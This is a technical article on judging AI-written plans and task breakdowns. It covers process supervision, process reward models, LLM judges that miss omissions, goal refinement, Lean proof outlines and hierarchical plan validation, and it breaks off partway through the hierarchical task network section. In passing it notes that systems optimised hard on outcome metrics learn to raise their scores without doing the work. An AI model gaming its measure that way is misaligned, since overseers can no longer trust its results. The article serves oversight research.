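# Supervising plans and task breakdowns whose correctness is hard to define

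## Why a plan is hard to mark right or wrong

Plan supervision means judging a plan before anyone carries it out. A plan is a set of steps, usually in order, proposed for reaching a goal. A breakdown, also called a "decomposition" in the research literature, divides a task or question into subtasks whose results should add up to the whole. The overseer is the person or system that accepts or rejects the plan, and the executor is the person or system that carries it out. Grant committees and building inspectors have long done this sort of work. AI researchers took it up because language models, the AI systems that produce text, now write plans for people and other programs, and because developers can train a model on judgements of its separate steps as well as on its results.

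Some steps are easy to judge. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual lines of worked mathematics problems. One problem is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution goes from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 2(3x − 7). A checker needs only these two lines and the rules of algebra to tell whether the second follows from the first.

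A plan for a factory that ships its orders late might open with "first find the bottleneck". That step doesn't follow logically from anything before it, and because it is an instruction, it is neither true nor false. A reviewer can instead assess the claim behind it, roughly that finding the bottleneck and then doing the rest of the plan will get the orders out on time. That claim is about the future, and it may hold for one factory manager and fail for another. Mathematics also has steps like this, such as a decision to try induction. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark steps as neutral as well as good or bad, partly to cover steps that are valid but make poor suggestions.

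A small case shows the trouble in more detail. A clinic moves its appointment book to new software over a weekend, and the plan is:

1. Export the appointments from the old system.
2. Convert the file to the new system's format.
3. Import the file into the new system.
4. Give staff their logins.

Each step is reasonable. But nobody stops new bookings in the old system before the export, so a patient who books on Saturday afternoon, after the export, will be missing from the new system.

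### What stands in the way of a verdict

Several quite different plans would work for the clinic. It could move one doctor's appointments at a time, or run both systems side by side for a month. A reviewer who compared these with a reference plan would mark down good plans for being different. By contrast, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses school problems whose answers are all whole numbers, so a program can check each result against the answer key.

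Single steps can be just as hard to judge. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the actions of agents, which are language models that act in an environment, for instance by browsing the web, have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong button can press the back button and lose almost nothing. An agent posting a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a move away from the goal but is necessary to reach it.

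Whether a step is any good also depends on who will carry it out. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how much tin to add to 100 kg of copper to lower the mixture's melting point to 800 °C. A natural first subtask is to determine the melting points of tin and copper. A search agent may fail at this because the query concerns two things, but succeed when the planner splits it into one search per metal. *ADaPT* (2023), an early response to this problem, breaks a task down further only when the executor has difficulty with it, which raised success by up to 33 percentage points on one set of tasks. The planner in *TaReD* (2026) looks at the available tools beforehand and stops dividing the task once a short run of tool calls can handle the current goal. In both methods, the right level of detail depends on the executor.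 A reviewer who sees only the text of the plan cannot tell whether "convert the file" is one step or ten, because the job takes the software supplier's technician ten minutes but could take a receptionist all weekend.

People also leave requirements out when they state a goal. The clinic's manager probably never said that no booking may get lost, because everybody takes it for granted, but the case against the four-step plan rests entirely on that requirement. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios around such unstated requirements. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The examples are ordinary enough, but the result is a poor guide to how models handle ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh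 and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

*LHAW* (2026) examines how agents fail when a task description lacks information, and sorts the missing information into four kinds: goals, constraints, inputs, and context. Missing constraints are probably the worst for an overseer. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents follow constraints less well when the user leaves them unclear, and that they seldom ask about them. So a plan can reach the overseer containing a guess that nobody has flagged.

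Execution eventually produces evidence about a plan, but the evidence comes late and is hard to interpret. The clinic learns nothing before Monday, and a lost booking may not surface until the patient turns up weeks later. The faulty plan works if nobody books after the export, and a corrupted file could make a good plan fail. AI executors also often do something other than the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), agents declared a plan and then worked in a general-purpose loop of reasoning and acting. On one set of tasks, they preserved the structure of a four- or five-step plan 36.5% to 49.6% of the time, and of a six- or seven-step plan 4.8% to 21.4% of the time. When an agent succeeds after departing from its plan, the success is good evidence about the agent but weak evidence about the plan.

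### Supervising process and supervising outcomes

An overseer can judge a system by its results (outcome supervision) or by the steps it takes to reach them (process supervision). A plan that nobody has carried out has no results, so its overseer can judge only the process.

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for literature review, makes one of the fuller cases for supervising process rather than outcomes. Its example is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by, but they expected it to work because it was built from well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. For a system that advises on business decisions, outcome supervision would train it on later returns, so that it learns to recommend what looks good in hindsight, while process supervision would train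 it on actions that look good to a careful human in advance.

Ought gives two reasons for preferring foresight. First, data on outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather for long-horizon work such as policy or institutional planning. Second, a system pushed hard to score well on a measure of outcomes will eventually find ways to raise its score without doing the work. Ought proposes factored cognition, which breaks a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks that a person can check. It remarks in passing that making the breakdown is one more subtask. This matters because if people can judge the small pieces but not the division into pieces, the top-level step goes unsupervised.

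The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes outcome supervision as low in cost and highly reliable where answers have a clear standard, whereas it finds process rewards subjective and inconsistent. Ought concedes that training the whole system on results can almost always do better on any single metric. The value of process supervision depends mainly on the reviewer's foresight. If that foresight is good, process supervision can be used on tasks that outcome data cannot cover, but a reviewer with poor foresight ends up approving whatever looks sensible.

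Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of outcome and process supervision, using grade-school word problems. Without reward models, the two methods had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision. But among solutions with the right answer, models trained only on final answers made a wrong step at least 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The size of that gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed about individual errors.

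A correct answer can hide a missing action, just as it can hide a wrong line of algebra. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct runs by agents working with medical records and planted one fault in each. In 38 of them, the fault was a deleted laboratory check that had to come before a medical order. The order and the final answer stayed the same, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs. No judge who sees only the answer could do better, because the faulty and correct runs give the same one. Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flags a faulty run than the correct version, with 0 meaning that the judge can't tell them apart. For faults that leave the answer unchanged, language-model judges scored about 0 when they saw only the task and the answer, 0.49 when they also saw the agent's actions, and 0.81 when they saw the records system's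 responses too. Reviewing a plan is closest to the second case, because the reviewer sees the intended actions but no responses yet. In that case, the judges also flagged 44% of the correct runs.

Developers often supervise process with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main uses for step scores: choosing among candidate solutions and supplying rewards while another model learns. Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model to estimate, after each step, the probability that the step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution.

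Multiplying the step scores can penalize a plan for including a step it needs. Suppose such a model gives each of the clinic's four steps a 0.95 chance of being correct. The plan then scores 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. Adding the missing step, closing the old system to new bookings, at the same 0.95 improves the plan but lowers its score to about 0.77. A model could avoid this by giving the export a lower score when the plan doesn't close the old system first, but it would already have to detect the missing step to do so.

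*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "process reward model". The score can stand for the correctness of a step, or for the chance that work continuing from that step will succeed. Xi and colleagues use the second sense for their agents. They write Q^π(s, a) for the expected final result when an executor with policy π (its way of choosing actions) takes action a in situation s and carries on from there. V^π(s) is the average of Q over the actions that this executor would choose in s, and the difference, A = Q − V, is positive when an action is better than the executor's average choice. The login page can score well on this definition even though it leads away from the comment box. But Q, V and A all depend on π, so the same step can get a different score with a different executor, as in the tin-and-copper problem.

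Models that score correctness have become good at judging mathematics. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in worked solutions. Most steps in ProcessBench are more like the algebra above than like a planning step such as "first find the bottleneck".

### States, actions, preconditions and effects

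In planning research, a state is a description of how things stand at one moment, such as the old system holding the appointments while the new one is empty. An action changes the state. Its preconditions are what must hold before it, and its effects are what it changes. The precondition for importing is that a converted file exists, and the effect is that the new system contains whatever is in the file. *HDDL* (2019) is a formal language for planning problems in which large tasks break down into smaller ones. A solution must be executable from the initial state, so each action's preconditions must hold when its turn comes.

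People notice some skipped preconditions because a later step fails, as when an import fails because the file was never converted. But if the old system hasn't been closed to new bookings, the export still runs normally and produces a file that is out of date by evening. Ghafouri's deleted laboratory checks are similar, because the order goes through with or without them.

Checks between steps can expose some of these gaps. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which a plan might omit the link between reading a file and analysing it. The analysis then runs on incomplete input, its output fails a validation check, and a recovery procedure starts. But this check happens during execution, so it comes too late if an earlier step was irreversible.

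### Sound, complete, non-redundant and solvable

If "correct" is too coarse a judgment for a plan, an overseer can check narrower properties. Li, Xie and colleagues require the subtasks of a breakdown to be solvable, complete and non-redundant. *SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists unsoundness, incompleteness and redundancy as the errors of a decomposition step, which adds soundness as a fourth property.

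| Property | Meaning | How the clinic's plan could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Every subtask is correctly stated, and none works against the goal or another subtask | Staff wipe the old system before anyone has checked the import |
| Complete | If every subtask succeeds, the result meets the goal and all its constraints | Nobody stops new bookings in the old system before the export |
| Non-redundant | Dropping any subtask would make the breakdown incomplete | Staff also retype Monday's appointments by hand |
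| Solvable (said of a single subtask) | Some available executor can carry it out | Nobody on duty that weekend can convert the file |

A reviewer can point to an unsound step, such as "wipe the old system", because it is written in the plan. Recognising the fault still requires reading the steps around it, since wiping the system after a successful check would be fine. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to look for the first major mistake in a solution, defined as a step that contains incorrect information or that someone would have to undo before the solution could be correct. The premature wipe fits this definition well, because if the import has failed, only undoing the wipe would save the appointments, and nobody can undo it. The missing booking freeze fits badly because there is no step to mark.

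Checking completeness therefore needs a different procedure. The reviewer supposes that every step succeeds, then looks for a way the goal could still fail. One such case, like the patient who books on Saturday afternoon, is enough to show that the plan is incomplete. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the plan is complete, because the reviewer may not have thought of it.

Machine reviewers are notably bad at noticing what is missing from a text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested language models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They gave each judge a clean note and a flawed copy, and measured how often it scored the flawed one lower; a coin flip would give 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when content was added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was omitted.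 Neither rewording the question nor taking votes helped much. Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness even when models had the original document beside the shortened one. With lists of code changes, none of 14 models scored above 40 out of 100 at naming the deleted lines, while the three models also tested on finding inserted lines all scored at least 86 on that task. Those models are old by now, but the clinical result is recent and shows the same pattern. Human reviewers may not share the weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

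In the clinical notes, omissions were easier to find when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of the clean ones. Reviewing a plan would be harder because there is no transcript to check it against. The reviewer would have to draw the list from the goal, and when people state a goal, they leave out exactly the sort of requirement that the booking freeze serves.

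A needless step is visible in the plan but looks normal. Retyping Monday's appointments is ordinary work for clinic staff, and reading that step alone won't show that the import has already entered them. To test a step, a reviewer can remove it and check whether the remaining steps still reach the goal. This means repeating the completeness check for every step, and it only works if the plan is complete to begin with. Running the plan usually won't reveal the fault either. In the plans that *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* describes, a needless dependency just makes one step wait for another.

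The definition is also stricter than most people's idea of prudence, because it assumes that every other step succeeds and so counts a backup as redundant. If the clinic wants Monday's list safe even when the import fails, that requirement belongs in the goal. The retyping is then no longer needless, though a printout would be a more sensible backup. Li, Xie and colleagues make a related distinction. They want duplicated subtasks removed, but they favour having spare agents in case one becomes unavailable.

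An overseer can't judge solvability from the plan alone. They have to know who is on duty and what those people can do, or let them try. For a system of agents, the direct test is to send every subtask to every agent, which takes m × n calls for m subtasks and n agents. Li, Xie and colleagues found that this took too many calls to be practical, so they trained a model to predict from an agent's description how well it would do. Solvability shouldn't be left until after the other three properties are settled, because a plan can have all three and still be unworkable. For example, the single-step plan "get every appointment into the new system and make sure staff can use it" is sound, complete because it restates the goal, and free of redundant steps, but nobody at the clinic knows how to do it.

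## Checking an outline before its parts are worked out

An outline names the parts of a plan but leaves out how to do them. An outline for the clinic's change of software could be "Stop new bookings, move the appointments, give staff their logins." A reviewer can already ask whether the parts would achieve the goal if they all succeeded (completeness) and whether each part can succeed (solvability).

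### Whether the subgoals add up to the goal

Requirements engineers work out what a piece of software must do before anyone builds it, and they have had an exact version of this test since the 1990s. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, set conditions for replacing a goal G with subgoals G₁ to Gₙ. Write D for the domain facts, which hold whether or not anyone builds the software, such as physical laws and regulations. The conditions are:

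- **Entailment:** D, G₁, …, Gₙ ⊨ G. In every situation where the domain facts and all the subgoals hold, the goal holds too.
- **Minimality:** if any one subgoal is left out, D and the remaining subgoals no longer entail G.
- **Consistency:** D, G₁, …, Gₙ ⊭ false. There is at least one situation in which the domain facts and all the subgoals hold together.

Entailment corresponds to completeness, and minimality to non-redundancy. Consistency covers the part of soundness that rules out conflicting subgoals. It has to be a separate condition because anything follows from a contradiction, so an outline with contradictory parts would pass the entailment test for any goal.

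*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) gives an example from ambulance dispatch. The goal is that within three minutes of a call, the service mobilises an ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes. The paper splits this into filing the incident, allocating an ambulance and mobilising the allocated ambulance. Whoever writes these subgoals formally also has to prove that they entail the goal. The proof depends on details, such as time limits, that a list of names can leave out and still look complete. If each subgoal had its own limit of two minutes, the service could meet all three and still take six minutes to mobilise an ambulance.

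For the clinic, let G be that on Monday morning the new system holds exactly the appointments then in force, and staff can log in. The four-step plan has these subgoals:

- G₁: the export file holds exactly the appointments that the old system held at the moment of export.
- G₂: the converted file holds the same appointments as the export file.
- G₃: the new system holds exactly the appointments in the converted file.
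- G₄: every member of staff has a working login.

G₁, G₂ and G₃ together imply that the new system holds what the old one held at the moment of export. But G is about Monday morning, so the proof also needs a statement A, that nobody makes, changes or cancels an appointment between the export and Monday morning. A doesn't follow from D, because patients can book at the weekend. If a patient books on Saturday afternoon, D and all four subgoals still hold but G is false, so the entailment fails.

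The clinic could supply A by adding a subgoal that the old system accepts no changes after the export. If the clinic took no bookings at weekends, A would already be a domain fact. The main weakness of the test is that it can't distinguish between these two repairs. A manager who wrongly believes that nobody books at weekends can add that belief to D, and the original four steps will pass.

*Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (Letier and van Lamsweerde, 2002) gives a more serious case, in which an aircraft should enable reverse thrust when it is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot observe this directly, so the paper replaces the goal with the subgoal of enabling reverse thrust when the wheels are turning, and the assumption that the plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels turn. Together these entail the goal. But a plane that aquaplanes on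 a wet runway can move without its wheels turning, which makes the assumption false. An overseer should therefore read the assumptions under an outline at least as carefully as its steps.

The other two conditions matter once the clinic starts repairing its plan. With the booking freeze added, the outline fails minimality because retyping Monday's appointments is unnecessary. Now suppose a doctor insists that patients be able to book online all weekend, and online bookings go into the old system. The outline then contradicts itself. It still passes the entailment test, but a contradictory outline would pass for any goal.

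A reviewer still needs a way to think of A in the first place. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that people's first statements of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal. For each statement, they look for obstacles, which are things that could stop it from holding. If a journal's goal is to get reviews back within four weeks, the obstacles include a reviewer who is mistaken about the deadline, a lost request and a file the reviewer can't open. Engineers can then weaken the goal, add a subgoal that prevents the obstacle or reduces its effects, or give the job to someone else.

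This gives a plan reviewer narrower questions, such as "what could make the exported file out of date by Monday?", in place of "is anything missing?", which Fox and colleagues found machine judges very bad at answering. That ought to help, much as working from a list of facts helped the judges of clinical notes.

### Proof outlines with blank lemmas

Few people write out the entailment proof for a plan like the clinic's, but in formal mathematics a program can check such a proof. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify line by line. Its keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean provisionally accepts it. A mathematician or a model can therefore state some lemmas (smaller theorems that help to prove a larger one), put "sorry" in place of their proofs, and prove the main theorem from them. If Lean accepts the result, the lemmas entail the theorem.

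Suppose the theorem is that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n. Here are three outlines that Lean would accept:

1. The lemmas are that 2 divides n³ − n and that 3 divides n³ − n. A number that both 2 and 3 divide is a multiple of 6.
2. The lemma is that 12 divides n³ − n. Any multiple of 12 is a multiple of 6.
3. The lemma is that n³ − n leaves no remainder when divided by 6.

Only the first outline is useful. The lemma in outline 2 is false, since n = 2 gives 6, and the lemma in outline 3 restates the theorem. Lean accepts all three, but this shows only that they are complete.

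Several recent provers make outlines like these and then break down any lemma they can't prove directly. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) pairs a general language model with a smaller one trained to write Lean proofs. The system first tries to prove the theorem outright. If that fails, the general model drafts an outline with unproved subgoals, and Lean checks that proving them would complete the proof. The specialised model then attempts each subgoal four times. If all four attempts fail, the general model judges whether the subgoal is true and properly stated. If it isn't, the system revises the outline. Common faults are mathematical errors, missing conditions and mistakes caused by Lean's subtraction rule for natural numbers, under which 2 minus 3 is 0. If a subgoal looks true but the system can't prove it, the system breaks it down in the same way. *Hilbert* solved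 70.0% of PutnamBench, a set of 660 problems from a North American undergraduate competition.

The order of these checks makes sense for an overseer too. Varambally and colleagues try to prove a subgoal before asking whether it is true, because the specialised model takes little compute to run and a proof is conclusive. But a reviewer of ordinary plans rarely has a test of a subgoal that is both easy to run and conclusive.

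Once Lean has checked an outline's structure, the lemmas still have to be judged. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, value an outline if its lemmas are all true and the hardest of them is strictly easier than the theorem. While training the model that writes outlines, they have another model try to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary mathematical language, which they found more efficient than refuting it formally. That model must ignore the outline's other lemmas, because those may also be false. When the finished system works on a problem, it tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma in Lean. If it disproves a lemma, it revises the outline, and if it can do neither, it breaks the lemma down further. The system solved 87.9% of the problems in PutnamBench.

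"Strictly easier" is hard to check, and a system that skips the check can keep returning to the same goals. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, added a language model that reviews each proposed breakdown and checks whether the subgoals are relevant, simpler than the goal above them and likely to lead to a proof. With this reviewer, their system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. Without it, the system failed eight times on one of the hardest problems, which it had previously solved within two attempts. In one failed attempt, it expanded the definitions in a goal to get a new lemma, then folded them back up to get a subgoal identical to the goal two levels above. Lean accepted every link, and the system repeated the same breakdown until its budget ran out. Because the reviewer was removed for only one problem, the test shows that this fault occurs but not how common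 it is.

*LEAP* also deliberately breaks the minimality condition. While outlining, it may propose lemmas that the current proof doesn't need but that might help later. Kung and colleagues keep all goals and lemmas in one shared graph so that different branches can use the same lemma. With the graph, the system solved 56.7% of a set of hard olympiad-style problems, compared with 40.0% for a version that couldn't share lemmas between branches. This comparison measures the effect of sharing as a whole, so it is unclear how much the spare lemmas contribute. Unlike a spare step at the clinic, which takes up someone's Sunday, a spare lemma takes little effort and can't invalidate a proof.

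#### How often proposed lemmas fail

The most useful figures come from *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which breaks down proofs that a program meets its specification. The system checks each proposed breakdown in two ways. Lean first checks a proof that the lemmas entail the goal, and the proof must use every lemma. A tool called quickcheck then tests each lemma on random inputs to look for a counterexample. On three sets of problems, the entailment check rejected 44.9% to 59.4% of proposed breakdowns. Quickcheck found a false lemma in 31.8% to 46.4% of runs, each of which can include many breakdowns.

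The two sets of figures can't be added, because one counts breakdowns and the other counts runs. In the second set, nearly half of the runs could contain a false lemma even if only a small share of all lemmas were false. For example, if a run proposed ten lemmas and each had a 6% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 46% of runs would contain at least one false lemma. But quickcheck finds a counterexample only if its random inputs hit one, so some false lemmas must go undetected.

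The consistency condition is needed because a self-contradictory lemma can pass the entailment check. Li, Yang and colleagues give the example of a lemma stating that a list is empty and also has a length greater than zero. Any theorem follows from that contradiction, so without the consistency condition the system would waste effort trying to prove a lemma that can't be true.

They also score how much a breakdown simplifies the goal. The difficulty d of a statement is the number of logical and program operators in it. For a breakdown that passes both checks, the score is

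S = max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0),

where d̄ is a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' difficulties. A breakdown that fails either check scores 0. In their example, a goal with d = 18 splits into lemmas with d = 7 and d = 8. The smoothed maximum is at least 8, so S is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. If one lemma merely restates the goal, S is 0. The measure is crude, because a statement can be short and very hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem is. It still predicted results well on one set of problems. In about 90% of pairs made up of a problem that the system went on to prove and one that it didn't, the proved problem had the better breakdown according to an unnormalised form of the score.

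A system's failure to prove a lemma is weak evidence that the lemma is false. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), people took 138 machine-written lemmas that the models had left unsolved and proved 107 of them (78%). Provers still have to give up at some point. The one in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) stops at fixed limits on depth and number of attempts. When repeated attempts at the subgoals fail, *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) prompts its model to try a completely different strategy, noting that the current one may be wrong for the theorem. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it will discard some good outlines.

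Lean also checks an outline only against the goal as written. Chen and colleagues found that for some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, their system had proved only a trivial or simplified version, because the formal statement was wrong. The clinic's manager could make the same mistake by writing the goal as "the new system holds everything in the export file". The four steps entail that goal, but the patient from Saturday afternoon would still be missing.

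### Whether anyone can bring about a subgoal

A lemma only has to be true and provable, but a subgoal in a plan needs someone to bring it about. Letier and van Lamsweerde ask whether a given agent (a person, device or program) could do so, given what it can observe and what it can control. They prove that an agent can't realise a goal if and only if at least one of five conditions holds. Here are the conditions with examples from the clinic:

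| Why the agent can't realise the subgoal | Example |
|---|---|
| It can't observe something the subgoal depends on | The receptionist must start the import when the conversion ends, but can't see the conversion |
| It can't control something the subgoal constrains | The receptionist must close the old system to bookings, but only the supplier has the rights to do so |
| The subgoal depends on the future | The technician must export the data right after the last booking of the weekend |
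| Outside events can make the subgoal impossible | The technician must finish the import by Sunday night, and a power cut could last until Monday |
| The subgoal has no deadline | The manager must tell patients about the new system "at some point" |

A reviewer can go through this list without knowing how the agent will do the job. The last row is easy to overlook, because a manager who keeps putting off the announcement never breaks the instruction.

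Their definition is stricter than a plan reviewer needs. It requires that the agent can meet the goal without restricting its own behaviour more than the goal does. In their example, a controller must run a pump when the water is high but can't sense the water level. It could leave the pump on all the time, but the definition rules this out. Similarly, a receptionist at the clinic who can't tell when the export happens could refuse all bookings from Friday evening, and most managers would accept that for one weekend.

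### Bounds on what a high-level action can reach

The five conditions work best on a subgoal that is already precise. A step such as "move the appointments to the new system" doesn't specify the method. The technician could transfer everything at once or one doctor at a time, and the two methods might leave the new system in different states. Planning researchers call such a step a high-level action, and each way of carrying it out in concrete actions a refinement.

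In 2007, planning researchers proposed describing a high-level action by the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach. They called this "angelic" semantics because the choice among refinements will be made in the planner's interest. Computing the exact set can take as much effort as planning the details, so the method uses two approximations. The lower set contains only states that some refinement definitely reaches. The upper set contains every state that any refinement might reach, and possibly some that none can.

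This gives three verdicts on an outline:

- If the lower set contains a goal state, accept the outline, because some way of filling it in will work.
- If the upper set contains no goal state, reject the outline, because no way of filling it in will work.
- Otherwise, work out one of the high-level actions in more detail and test again.

Moving the appointments could lead to state c, where they are all in the new system but patients get no automatic reminders, or state d, where the reminders work too. The reviewer knows that a plain import works and has heard that reminders might carry over, so the lower set is {c} and the upper set is {c, d}. If the clinic only needs the appointments, c is good enough and the reviewer can accept the outline. If the clinic insists on reminders, the goal is {d}. The upper set includes d but the lower set doesn't, so the outline is undecided.

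The reviewer now needs to find out whether the import format has a field for reminders. If it does and the import uses it, d moves into the lower set and the outline passes. If it doesn't and the reminders can't be carried over another way, d is removed from the upper set and the outline fails. If the goal had been a state e outside the upper set, the reviewer could have rejected the outline without checking any file format.

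When an outline has several steps, the planner uses the sets reached after each action as the starting points for the next. Suppose the second action definitely reaches f from c and might reach g. From d, it definitely reaches h and nothing else. The lower set for the whole outline is {f}, since only c is certain after the first action. The upper set is {f, g, h}. If the goal is h, the only doubt is whether the first action can reach d, because the second action definitely reaches h from there. If the goal is g, the doubt is whether the second action can reach g from c, since the first action definitely reaches c. A reviewer can therefore use the bounds to decide which part of the outline to examine next.

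After accepting an outline, the planner can work backwards from the goal, choosing a specific state for each point between two actions. Each action then becomes a smaller problem with a known start and finish. If the lower sets are correct, each of these problems has a solution, and the planner never has to return to the outline. This is a stronger guarantee than Lean gives for an outline with blank lemmas, because it covers whether each part can be done as well as whether the parts together achieve the goal.

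However, this check only works if someone has written correct bounds. A lower set that includes unreachable states lets bad outlines through, and an upper set that leaves out a reachable state rejects good ones. A cautious reviewer can avoid both errors by using a very small lower set and a very large upper set, but then the check leaves nearly every outline undecided.

The angelic reading also applies only to choices the executor makes. For anything the executor doesn't control, the reviewer has to check whether every outcome leads to the goal. After the clinic's export, for example, patients decide whether to book appointments. A reviewer who put both outcomes, a booking and no booking, in the lower set would wrongly accept the original four-step plan, because one of them leads to the goal.

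### Outlines that can't be filled in

Many planners use outlines without any such bounds. They solve a simplified version of the problem first, then add the details, with no guarantee that the solution will still work. *The Downward Refinement Property*, by Bacchus and Yang (1991), defines when this always works. A hierarchy of simplified problems has the downward refinement property if, whenever the full problem has a solution, a planner can fill in every abstract solution without going back to change it. The paper studies this property for planners in the style of ABSTRIPS, an early program that ignored the less critical preconditions of actions at first and restored them level by level. It also gives conditions that guarantee the property for a given hierarchy and that a computer can check quickly.

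The property is convenient, but in a later report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang call it a strong requirement that is "not often met in practice". It could fail at the clinic. Suppose the outline is to close the old system to bookings, export the appointments, convert them and import them. Each step is possible on its own. But if the only way to refuse bookings is to shut the old system down, and the export runs only while that system is on, nobody can carry out the steps in this order. The full problem still has a solution. The clinic can leave the old system open and copy across any late changes by hand on Sunday night, after online booking has closed. The outline left out how the clinic would close the old system, and that detail determines whether the export is possible.

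The way one person does a step in a plan can use up time, money or access that another step needs, so a reviewer has to check that all the parts are possible together as well as separately. Lean's outlines don't have this problem. How one lemma is proved doesn't affect whether the others are true or provable, so separately written proofs always fit together. For plans, angelic bounds can help because they carry states forward from one step to the next. If the closing step always leaves the old system off, and the export can't start with it off, the upper set after the export is empty and the outline fails.

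When the property doesn't hold, the planner may have to try several outlines before it finds one it can fill in. In *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving*, Bacchus and Yang model the expected amount of work in this search in terms of the probability that an abstract solution can be refined. Outlining speeds up the search considerably when that probability is very high or very low, but doesn't necessarily help in between. If the probability is very high, the first outline usually works. If it's very low, the planner presumably rejects bad outlines before doing much work on their details. With a middling probability, the planner can do a lot of work on an outline before finding that it can't be filled in.

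A program that can generate thousands of plans can tolerate a low chance of success for each one if failures show quickly, but an overseer with one plan to review cannot. Even a high chance of success shrinks as details are added. If an outline has a 90% chance of surviving each of four rounds of added detail, it has about a 66% chance of surviving all four. Approval of an outline is therefore better treated as permission to work out the details than as permission to start carrying out the plan.

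Some robot planners start before they have settled the details and rely on undoing whatever goes wrong, which works as long as the actions are reversible. The clinic can risk discovering a problem with the file format on Saturday, because it can reopen its old system after a failed import and take bookings as before. But it can't restore a system it has wiped without a backup, so before anyone begins, the overseer should ask to see everything up to the wipe worked out in full, including how staff will check the import.

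## Checking a detailed plan against a formal model of the task

Once someone has filled in every step of an outline, a computer can check much of the result. It needs a formal model, which lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every available action. The simplest check is to simulate the plan. The program goes through the actions in order. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the plan fails, and if they do, the program updates the facts. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. In symbols, an action a can run in a state s if prec(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

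s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

where prec(a) is the set of preconditions, add(a) is the set of facts that the action makes true, and del(a) is the set that it makes false.

This model of the clinic's move leaves out the file conversion and the logins. At the start, the only fact is that the old system takes bookings. The goal is that the new system holds the appointments from the file and someone has checked the import.

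| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze bookings | Old system takes bookings | | Old system takes bookings |
| Export | | A file exists | |
| Import | A file exists | New system holds the file's appointments | |
| Check | New system holds the file's appointments | Import is checked | |

The plan "freeze, export, import, check" passes, but "freeze, import, export, check" fails at its second step because there is no file to import yet. The program can report that reason. The check is fast even for long plans, since it visits each step once. VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004, does this kind of validation. *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence* (Lauer, Lin and Bercher, 2025) calls it the standard verifier for plans without a hierarchy.

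The plan "export, import, check" also passes, even though it would lose the Saturday patient's booking, because the model has no fact about whether the file is up to date. A modeller could add that fact, have the export make it true only when bookings are frozen, and include it in the goal. Simulation would then catch the fault, but the modeller would have to think of out-of-date files first.

### Checking that a plan follows a known procedure

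A clinic that has changed software before may know that bookings have to stop before the export, even if nobody remembers why. Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) let a modeller write down such procedures. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, trace the idea to a planner from 1975. An HTN has these parts:

- **Primitive tasks** are actions that the executor can carry out directly, such as the export.
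- **Compound tasks**, such as "move the appointments", need breaking down first. They correspond to the high-level actions of the previous section.
- **Methods** each give one way to break down a compound task into subtasks, which can be primitive or compound.
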